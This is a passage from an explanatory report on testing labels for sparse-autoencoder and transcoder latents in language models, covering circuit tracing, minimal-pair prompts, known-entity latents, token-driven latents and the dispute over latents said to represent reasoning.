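The fixed connections can mislead, because two latents may be strongly connected but never active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked at the strongest connections to a latent that promotes the names of games and found many unrelated concepts. They got a cleaner list by multiplying each connection by the early latent's average activation on texts where the later latent is active, giving more weight to texts where the later latent is strongly active. A connection of 0.5 from a latent that is never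 active at the same time then scores 0, while a connection of 0.2 from one that averages 3 scores 0.6. The result depends on the text sample as well as the model's weights.

### Labelling latents without reading the texts

Dunefsky and colleagues used these tools to test whether tracing alone can reveal what a latent represents. They picked nine latents at random from a transcoder in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to label each one without seeing any text, identifying the texts that activated it only by index number. They could calculate activations and attributions on those texts and look at any fixed connection or de-embedding. They read the activating texts only after settling on a label. This order guards against confirmation bias, since someone who has already read the examples may notice only the connections that fit them.

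Researchers traced one latent's activation of 11.91 on a text they had not read. The current token contributed through latents whose top de-embedding tokens were variants of the semicolon, and earlier tokens contributed through latents for years, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text did contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Many of the latent's top examples also had a comma before the year, which had not appeared in the tracing. Removing the comma made little difference, as the activation was 12.48 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.13 without the comma.

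These are the results for all nine latents:

| Guess from tracing | What the texts showed | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic | The same | Success |
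| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases such as "with a total estimated" | A wider local context | Failure |
| Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

This is impressive for a method that involves reading no text, though the researchers judged their own guesses, and one of the five successes was a correct prediction that the latent would make little sense. The tracing also revealed much about the hidden texts, because first-layer latents often respond to a single token. In seven of the nine cases, the researchers therefore did not let themselves check which first-layer latents were active.

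Both failed guesses were too narrow. For "with a total estimated", the researchers had traced three texts, all chosen from the latent's strongest activations. Their guess fitted many of the strongest examples but not the weaker ones, which is the usual problem with relying on top examples. Much of the activation also came through attention from many earlier tokens, and those connections were hard to interpret.

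In the real model, the "caught" latent's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball", so it responds to the participle. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, and most of the difference disappeared. Tracing through transcoders can therefore miss details of the model's computation that the transcoders don't reproduce accurately.

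Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated a stricter version that uses only fixed connections and then checks that the suggested tokens activate the latent. It gave a confirmed label to 58.8% of the transcoder latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the others probably depend on context, so no list of tokens can describe them. For these, they trace contributions through attention heads on real texts. They then ask a language model to label the latent from those texts, with everything hidden except the active token and the tokens that contributed.

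### Labels from attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues extended this kind of tracing to a whole prompt. Their attribution graph has a node for each input token, active latent and likely output, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. A link's strength is the earlier node's activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt, with attention and normalization frozen. The strengths of the links into a latent add up to its activation before the threshold, so an interpreter can see everything that contributed to the latent on that prompt except why the attention patterns arose. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same calculation and states the same exception. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that also takes images, and still relies on human experts to work out the final explanation from the graph.

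Ameisen and colleagues label a latent in a graph by looking at its activating texts, the tokens it promotes and the latents it connects to. They sometimes start from an automatic label, but have generally found human labels more reliable. The connections are especially useful in the middle layers, where the texts alone are often vague.

These labels often describe a latent's role on one prompt rather than its general meaning. For example, on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues placed a latent in the "Michael Jordan" group although it activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

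A single prompt can also suggest the wrong role for a latent. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied a latent from the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". On that prompt its activation peaked on "is", at 3.6, as if it detected the verb. When they ran it on a handful of related sentences, its highest activation, about 63, was on "the" just before "capital", so they labelled it as promoting "capital". It was also active just before "seat of government" and before "Austin", which suggests that this label is a little too narrow.

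## How are prompts written to test a hypothesis about a latent?

Birardi and Paulo ran their "capital" latent on a few related sentences that they chose, instead of reading examples from a dataset. Choosing inputs helps because properties that occur together in natural text also occur together in a latent's activating examples, however many an interpreter reads. For example, code that contains a mistake often appears beside an error message or a request for help, so latents for each of these three could have much the same top examples. A researcher can write a prompt that contains the mistake without the other two.

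### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the property under test. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses "When Sam was at the park" and "When Sarah was at the park", which the model should continue with "he" and "she" respectively. A latent for grammatical gender should activate differently on the two prompts, unlike a latent for parks. Because "Sam" and "Sarah" also differ in spelling and in how common they are, the result has to hold for other names too.

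To design such a test, an interpreter first lists the rival hypotheses. Suppose someone has seen the invented flood latent active only on the names of rivers in flood reports. It might respond to river names anywhere, to river names only in flood reports, or to any place name in a flood report. The next step is to find prompts on which these hypotheses disagree:

| Prompt | River names | River names in flood reports | Place names in flood reports |
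|---|---|---|---|
| Flood reports from the Severn | Active | Active | Active |
| Fishing reports from the Severn | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Flood reports from the Cotswolds | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Fishing reports from the Cotswolds | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

Suppose a latent is active on text about floods on the Severn. It might represent the river, floods in general, or only floods on the Severn. Natural examples are mostly about floods on the Severn, and the latent would be active on these under all three hypotheses, so researchers write prompts that separate the river from the flooding. A prompt about fishing on the Severn tests whether the river alone activates the latent, and one about floods in the Cotswolds, a range of hills, tests whether flooding alone does. If the latent is active on fishing in the Cotswolds, all three hypotheses are wrong.

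The interpreter has to compare the latent's activation at the same position in each prompt, here the last token of the place name. "Cotswolds" may split into more tokens than "Severn", in which case a name with the same number of tokens would be better. The rest of the wording should also stay the same, because rewriting the whole sentence to remove the flood changes much else too. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared several ways of altering a prompt and found that adding context or wrapping the prompt in other text changed the set of active latents more than small local edits did.

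The label being tested determines what to hold constant across prompts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a latent for a grammatical property should still activate when the words change, while a latent for a particular word need not.

The interpreter should then repeat the test in several templates, because the flood latent might unexpectedly depend on the words "reports from". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a similar check on latents that track whether a question is answerable. Five variations of the prompt template made little difference to them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the task stayed the same.

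Finally, researchers need to compare a prompt's activation with the latent's activations on natural text. If the flood latent reaches 5.0 on natural flood reports, a value of 0.3 on the fishing prompt is above zero but much weaker. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model write counterexamples to a latent's label and uses explicit cut-offs. Text outside the label counts as a false positive only if its activation exceeds half the highest value on the original examples, and a paraphrase counts as a miss only if its activation is below 5% of that value. For the flood latent, the cut-offs would be 2.5 and 0.25, and anything between them would count as neither.

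### The code error latent

Templeton and colleagues tested a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet by ruling out possible explanations one by one. They chose code because it allows precise statements about what is correct. Their first prompt was a short Python function that added two arguments but had a bug, a variable misspelled as "rihgt". The latent was active almost continuously once the misspelling appeared.

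Many labels would fit that result, including "errors in Python", "misspellings" and "misspelt names in code". The next prompts removed them:

| Prompt | Latent | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | Active | Errors in Python |
| Typos in English prose | Inactive | Misspellings in any text |
| Division by zero | Active | Misspelt names in code |
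| Invalid input in a function call | Active | Misspelt names in code |

They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. Dataset texts that activated it, such as a macro that divides 1 by 0, support this. They said they had not established that the latent covers all forms of error, and they suspected that many latents represent different kinds.

The prompts don't rule out some other explanations. English prose isn't code and its typos don't break anything, so it differs from the buggy function in two ways. A misspelt word in a code comment would separate the two, because it is a typo in code that causes no error. Misspelt variables, division by zero and invalid input also tend to stop a program. A function called "add" that subtracts without raising an error would show whether the latent responds to wrong code in general or only to code that crashes.

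The researchers also set the latent to a large negative value on code with a bug, and the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added ">>>", the marker for a new line of Python input, the model rewrote the code correctly. They call the rewriting result delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

### The addition latent

Another latent in the same model is active on the names of functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues could test this one with something close to a minimal pair. They defined a function with the placeholder name "bar", and the latent was active on "bar" when the function added its inputs but not when it multiplied them. The name was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

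The latent could still have been responding to a plus sign in the definition of "bar". The function-composition test helps check this. The latent was active when the researchers redefined "bar" to call "foo", which performed addition, but not when "bar" instead called "goo", which multiplied. In both cases, the definition of "bar" contains no arithmetic, and whether it adds depends on the function it calls. Anyone repeating the test should define both "foo" and "goo" in both prompts, so that a plus sign appears either way and only the call differs.

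The latent also seems to matter to the model's computation. It was among the ten latents with the strongest attributions when the model had to execute code involving an addition function. Forcing it to be active on code without addition made the model behave as if it had been asked to add. This is unusually good evidence for a label as abstract as "addition functions", though it comes from only a few prompts. Python also uses the plus sign to join pieces of text, so a function that does this would be an obvious next case to test.

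### Known and unknown entities

Templates let researchers make the same kind of comparison on thousands of prompts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate whether a model knows about a person or thing. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted two Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them, as in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are noisy, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a film it doesn't know.

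They then read every latent's activation at the last token of the entity's name. A latent's separation score is the fraction of known entities on which it is active minus the fraction of unknown ones, or the reverse for a latent that marks unknown entities. A latent active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.75.

To find latents that work for more than one kind of entity, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. A latent that scores 0.6 on all four therefore ranks above one that scores 0.1 on songs and 0.9 on the other three. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens, then chose the top known-entity latent and the top unknown-entity latent. The best latents were in the middle layers.

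In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) used 800 entities from the held-out test set to measure how well the two chosen latents separate the groups in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group has a higher activation than a randomly chosen member of the other (ties count as half), so chance is 0.5. The known-entity latent was a good detector, scoring 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent was a moderate one, scoring 0.745.

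Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. The unknown-entity latent was active more often in both models, as expected, but in Gemma it missed nearly half of the songs, even though the model should hardly know them. The researchers note that some titles may have occurred in the training text anyway.

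Some of the individual examples are minimal pairs. The known-entity latent was active on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-entity latent on "20 Angry Men". The same was true of the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the made-up title "Turquoise Submarine". "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan" make a weaker pair, because the unknown-entity latent could be responding to the odd spelling rather than to an unfamiliar name.

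*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows how much the strangeness of made-up names can matter. It compares names the model knows, real names it doesn't know, and made-up names. It measures the dispersion of the activation vector rather than an SAE latent, but the same design can be used for latents. If dispersion tracked only familiarity, it would not distinguish real unknown names from made-up ones, and AUROC would be near 0.5. It was between 0.70 and 0.82. Ferrando and colleagues' main dataset is less exposed to this problem because its unknown entities are real ones from Wikidata.

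A subtler alternative explanation is that the latents track how predictable a token is, since the last word of a famous film title is easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations between activation and token probability of at most 0.067 across three models, which they call negligible. But a latent that is rarely active can't have a large correlation with anything that varies across all tokens. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that its active tokens were almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The correlation for the unknown-entity latent was zero, which is stronger evidence against this explanation. A set of known and unknown names with equally predictable last tokens would test the explanation directly.

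The two latents also show why interventions, like prompts, should keep a latent within its usual activation range. Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity latent's decoder vector to the residual stream at about twice the stream's normal size, and the chat model then declined to answer nearly every question about unknown entities. Che and Li reproduced a strong effect, raising the rate of declining from 33% to 79%. They then set the latent, at the entity's name only, to a value near the 95th percentile of its normal activations, and the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. A value beyond any seen on natural prompts raised it by 12 points.

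Che and Li's test of the known-entity latent uses particularly good prompt pairs, which ask the same question about the same entity and change only its name, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Over 500 such pairs, the model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name from the common-name prompt into the other prompt recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none. "Known entity" fairly describes when this latent is active, but it is a poor guide to what the model uses to recall the fact.

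### How hand-written tests go wrong

A handful of prompts can't establish sensitivity. If a latent were active on only 80% of the texts that fit its label, five matching prompts would all activate it about a third of the time.

Prompts that researchers write are also often short and about unusual subjects, such as fishing reports from the Cotswolds. Tian and colleagues found that many latents need a longer context to activate, so inactivity on a short prompt is weaker evidence than activity. An interpreter can partly avoid these problems by changing one word in a real passage that activates the latent.

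People tend to write prompts that fit the label they already believe, and automated methods can have the same fault built in. *SAEExplainer* instructs a language model to write varied sentences that should activate the latent strongly and "unambiguously match the feature description". On their own, such sentences can't reveal that a label is too narrow, because a latent active on all English text would also activate on them.

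Choosing the latent or the threshold after seeing the results is harder to notice. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) has a figure of latents that seem to mark classes of sentence, such as paradoxes. The author selected these latents using the same small set of prompts shown in the figure, and so calls them candidates rather than established detectors. Chance alone can produce impressive candidates. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents, each active on a random 10% of prompts, and an interpreter compares ten paradoxes with ten ordinary sentences. About nine latents will be active on at least five of the paradoxes and none of the ordinary sentences.

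Interpreters have similar freedom in choosing the activation threshold. If typos in prose produced an activation of 0.4 in a "code error" latent, an interpreter could count the latent as active with a threshold of 0 or inactive with a threshold of 0.5, whichever suited the label. The remedy is to set the threshold using natural text before running the prompts, and to test the chosen latent on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

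### Building test sets systematically

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32,000 prompts to test latents for subject–verb agreement. The prompts combine ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, with each subject and distractor in the singular and the plural (10 × 40 × 20 × 2 × 2). In "The nurse near the cabinets", changing "nurse" to "nurses" changes the correct verb, while changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" does not. The distractor is a good control because both edits change the number of a noun, so a latent that responds only to plural nouns will respond to both edits. Matching words occupy the same token positions, and the researchers use separate templates and words for selecting latents and for testing them.

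Careful pairs can still pick out the wrong latents. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched six models for latents that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs by a word and is not. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentences, set the top ones to zero, and required three results together:

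- Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, by more than when random latents are set to zero.
- Grammatical sentences barely change.
- The effect on ungrammatical sentences exceeds the effect on grammatical ones.

The top latents usually met only the requirement about ungrammatical sentences. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2 small, met all three requirements with statistical significance. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the candidates raised the log-likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of the grammatical ones by 0.23. Someone who checked only the difference in activation, or only the effect on ungrammatical sentences, would have concluded that they had found a latent for agreement errors. Hardy and Padó think the candidates often encode general fluency, but say their ranking may have missed the right latents or the SAEs may never have learned them.

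Larger contrasts between prompts are easier to generate but less informative about a single latent. For *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) had a language model write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, with the stories in each pair differing in perspective or context. This suits their purpose of scoring whole SAEs, but the two stories differ in hundreds of words, so a latent that responds differently to them could be tracking any of those differences.

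The agent described in *From Input to Output* automatically varies templates and surrounding context to find what activates a latent. It revises its hypothesis and repeats the process until the hypothesis passes its criteria or the revisions stop. Because each revision fits the hypothesis more closely to prompts the agent has already tried, the final hypothesis should be tested on new prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly rate selected activating examples as weak evidence for a label, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative texts as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they look for counterexamples and near misses, which are texts that resemble the concept but lack it, and for a label that distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

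## Does the latent respond to a word or to a concept?

Suppose a latent's strongest examples are all mathematical texts with "the" highlighted. The latent might represent the word "the", mathematical writing in general, or "the" only when it appears in mathematics. The dashboard could look much the same in all three cases.

### From tokens to contexts

A token-identity latent responds to a particular token in any context. Bricken and colleagues found many of these in their smaller dictionaries, including latents that seemed to be active on every "P" that the tokenizer had split from the start of a word, as in "P" + "attern". A contextual latent is active on many different tokens, as long as the surrounding text is of the right type. One latent in their smallest dictionary seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings.

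Token-in-context latents fall between responding to a word and responding to a concept. One such latent is most active on "the" in mathematical text, where it promotes words such as "denominator" and "latter". It is also active on "special" and "this" in the same kind of text, because a noun phrase often follows those words too. "A mathematical noun phrase comes next" would therefore be a better label than "the word 'the' in mathematics", which is slightly wrong.

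Token-in-context latents are very common. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. Latents that look like pure token or pure context latents in a small dictionary often split into token-in-context latents in a larger one. For example, a larger dictionary had a separate latent for "the" in machine learning text, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier" as the next word.

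Bricken and colleagues think that splitting also explains the "P" latents. A model has little reason to use its MLP to detect a single token, because it can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without the MLP. They suggest that the model has many directions, each for "P" in a different context, and that a small dictionary merges them. If they are right, "the token P" accurately describes the latent but not any single thing the model represents.

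### Why dictionaries learn so many token latents

SAE training minimises the average error over all tokens, so frequent tokens strongly influence what the SAE learns. Suppose 4% of tokens are "the" and 0.01% come from discussions of medieval law. A latent that lowers the squared error by 1 on every "the" lowers the average by 0.04. A latent for medieval law would have to lower the squared error by 400 on each of its tokens to help as much.

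Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, point to this imbalance and to a second cause, which is that the current token accounts for much of the activation vector, even in deep layers. They estimated that 35–45% of the latents in a public collection of SAEs for GPT-2 small mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They examined the first 21 latents of the layer 8 SAE by hand. Eight responded to a single token, such as "Pier" or "told", and five to a small set of tokens, such as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved".

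Their solution is to give the SAE a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If t is the current token, the reconstruction becomes

reconstruction = b + table(t) + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The table starts with the activation vector that the model produces for each token on its own, and training then adjusts these vectors. The latents only need to represent what the context adds. The encoder doesn't use the table, so an interpreter calculates latent activations in the usual way.

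Tokenized SAEs add a lookup table with one vector per token. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to a single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding the table raised the average for a TopK SAE from 1.7 to 3.0. However, a public SAE already scored 2.5, and they warn that the sample is small. Many of the remaining latents respond to short phrases, such as a number followed by "feet" or "meters", rather than abstract ideas.

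### Tests that tell the kinds apart

An interpreter can try the same token in different contexts and different tokens in the same context. In this invented example, three latents are all active on "the" in a mathematical proof:

| Latent | "the" in a proof | "the" in a novel | "angle" in a proof | "angle" in a novel | Share the token predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-identity | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
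| Token-in-context | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Contextual | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The last column shows the share of the variance in activation that the current token predicts, assuming the four cases are equally common. The calculation replaces each activation with the latent's average for that token, then divides the variance of these averages by the variance of the original activations. The token-in-context latent averages 2.5 on "the" and 0 on "angle", so its share is 1.56 / 4.69, or 33%.

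On natural text, this measure can make a contextual latent look like a token latent. "Denominator" rarely appears outside mathematics, so the token alone predicts the context fairly well. Words common in many kinds of text give a fairer test.

Researchers can also test the latent on the same concept in other words or languages, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge. A synonym is a weak test because some latents respond to a short list of synonyms, like the one for "solved" and "resolved". A translation, or a description that avoids all the usual words, is a stricter test.

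Dooms and Wilhelm tested how much context a latent needs. They took the text that activated a latent most strongly and ran the model on only its last token, then its last two, and so on, until the activation reached 90% of its original value. If one token is enough, the latent probably responds to the token itself. If it takes many, the label should mention the context.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

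A token label can be correct without describing anything the model learned. To check how much of their dictionary depended on learning, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these.

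Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, they gave Llama the label and texts with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

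In many settings, labels from the random networks scored about as well as labels from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. This is probably because a random network still responds to the word "nature" in a similar way each time, and an SAE can pick up that regularity.

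Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. They caution that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness. A latent for eight unrelated words would score as highly as one for eight words about a single subject.

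A good score for a label based only on activating text is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept, especially if the label names a token. The score is better evidence if the label depends on context. Evidence from the model's outputs is stronger still, because the SAE isn't trained on them.

### Does the model use token latents?

Token latents can still affect a model's output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents whose decoder vector was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. They set each latent to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that token. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and SAEs, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other latents with similar activations. Removing these token latents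 in early layers mostly disrupted later layers, whereas removing them in late layers changed the output more directly.

Most of these effects are too small to justify the word "necessary". Ordinary nouns made up about half of the latents, and removing one lowered the logit by only 0.063 on average, which cuts the odds of that token by about 6%. Numbers had the largest effect, at 0.52, or about 41%. A latent for "river" is also mostly active on "river" itself, so the test usually measures how likely the model is to write "river" twice in a row. A fall in that logit shows that the latent helps to represent the word, but not that the model relies on it for its usual predictions.

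The effects also varied across SAEs. Removing a latent from SAEs on two Llama-based models left its token at roughly the same rank among that layer's predictions 96–98% of the time, presumably because other latents carried the same information. On the two Gemma 2 models, this happened 62–71% of the time. The SAEs and the models both differed, so the cause is unclear.

The number of token latents depends heavily on how they are defined. Using activating texts instead of decoder vectors, Cho and colleagues found 364 across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, far fewer than Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate for the same family of SAEs. They counted a latent only if at least 12 of its top 20 activations were on one complete word and its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest. A latent that activated equally on every "the" would fail the second requirement, even though it is clearly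 a token latent.

### The dispute over reasoning latents

Separating words from concepts is particularly hard when a latent seems to represent reasoning. Models that write out their reasoning tend to use words such as "wait" and "alternatively" when they reconsider, so a latent that is active at those points might represent reconsideration or just those words.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that some latents do represent reasoning. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its larger R1 model. To find candidates, they chose ten words that were more typical of R1's written reasoning than of reference solutions to the same problems. They then gave each latent a ReasonScore, which is high if the latent's activation is concentrated between two tokens before and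 three tokens after those words. The score penalises latents that respond to only a few of the ten.

One group of researchers read the dashboards of the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that they associated with uncertainty, exploration and reflection. They then increased the activation of some of these latents while the model solved problems. With the best latent for each test, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, from 93.2% to 95.4% on 500 mathematics problems, and from 50% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions. The model also wrote longer reasoning. The researchers compared models and found evidence that these latents appear only after reasoning training.

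The gains are less impressive than they look because each is the best result from seven latents, and no latent was best on all three tests. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. More importantly, neither the selection nor the steering can distinguish a latent for reasoning from a latent for particular words. ReasonScore is based on activation near particular words, and a latent that only made "wait" more likely might also lead a model to check its work more often.

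To test the simpler explanation, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes what happens when researchers insert the words without the reasoning. They studied six models, including the one that Galichin and colleagues used, with the same SAE. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they did the following:

1. They chose the 100 latents whose peak activations differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary text.
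2. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly.
3. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase.
4. They measured how much the latent's activation rose, in standard deviations.

Inserting the words raised the activation of 45–90% of the candidate reasoning latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the combination. That threshold is low, and the researchers counted the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. But a large share of the candidates, about 44%, rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations in the 14 combinations that cover the three main models. The researchers call these latents "token-driven".

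Gemini 3 Pro then had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining latents from each combination. It classed none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning latents. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the word "wait" always adds 3 along one direction, while reasoning adds a vector of the same length spread evenly over 100 directions, or 0.3 along each. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.5 from every value and sets negative results to zero would keep 2.5 of the word's signal and none of the reasoning signal. This conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning has no consistent direction of its own, which is much of what the dispute is about. The researchers present the argument only as motivation for their experiments.

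The experiments don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. On their SAE, 77 of the 100 candidates from one dataset and 59 from the other were sensitive to inserted words, and the 40 others that Gemini examined all failed. But the researchers didn't use ReasonScore to choose the candidates, so the 46 latents may not have been among them. The steering test covered only three latents in a Gemma model, where accuracy stayed the same or fell, so it is weak evidence about the gains in the DeepSeek model.

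Ten rounds of searching for counterexamples might also reject labels that nobody disputes, since most latents fail to activate on some text that fits their label. Running the same search on some latents with undisputed labels would show how strict the test is. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is strict and that their conclusions concern single latents with one meaning. A latent could respond to both verbal cues and aspects of reasoning, or reasoning could be spread across many latents.

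On balance, the study gives good reason to doubt labels such as "self-correction" for latents that researchers found through their association with reasoning text. Even if increasing such a latent's activation improves the model's answers, "words that accompany reconsideration" is a safer label until researchers show that the latent responds to reconsideration without the usual words.

### Representing longer passages

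*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply. It accepts the criticism of ordinary SAEs but attributes the problem to their focus on single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, averaging the activation vectors over each passage of 32 to 512 tokens. For comparison, they trained two SAEs on the same text in the usual way, one token at a time.

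Researchers chose a latent from each SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning, and set its detection threshold before the final tests. They then removed the usual cue words from passages while keeping the reasoning. For backtracking, the passage-level SAE's latent still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level SAEs' latents detected under 5%. The passage-level latents largely ignored passages that kept the words but not the reasoning. One token-level SAE did best on the original passages, which contained the cue words, so a test on those alone would have favoured the wrong SAE.

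These results suggest that the model's activations contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on words like "wait", but they don't show that the latent tracks the model's own reasoning. A model can recognise a change of plan in a text, such as a passage in which travellers find a road blocked and try another, without changing its own plan.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, had already tried a similar approach on conversations in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They averaged the activation vectors over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. Averaging favours signals that persist through the message. In a turn of 200 tokens, a signal of strength 5 on a single token adds 0.025 to the average, while a signal of strength 1 on every token adds 1.

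In one example, an assistant says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The active latents in the turn-averaged SAE had labels about incorrect answers to number puzzles, while those in the per-token SAE had labels about digits and arithmetic. The researchers picked their examples to illustrate this contrast, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

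Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares per-token latents with turn-averaged ones, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time using per-token latents and 74% of the time using turn-averaged ones. Per-token latents often correspond to specific words in the turn, which makes the turn easy to recognise. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time.

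Labels still need testing after averaging. The latent labeled as responding to incorrect puzzle answers might respond to puzzles about digits, especially if models often get them wrong. An interpreter could check by changing the assistant's incorrect answer, 95, to the correct one, 88. If the latent is just as active, its label should not mention errors.

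## Does one latent carry more than one meaning?

Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, but SAE latents can be polysemantic too. When a dashboard shows texts that don't seem to belong together, there are four possible explanations:

- The latent has several unrelated meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives an example from the neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had described one neuron as possibly monosemantic, but its strongly activating texts fell into groups about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".
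- The latent has one broad meaning. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that a latent matching "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may simply represent yellow.
- The latent has one main meaning, with noise at low activations. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent is an example, since most of its weakest activations are on other text.
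- The latent has a meaning that the interpreter hasn't recognised. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied look meaningless on a dashboard, but track parts of speech or carry signals about particular letters in the output.

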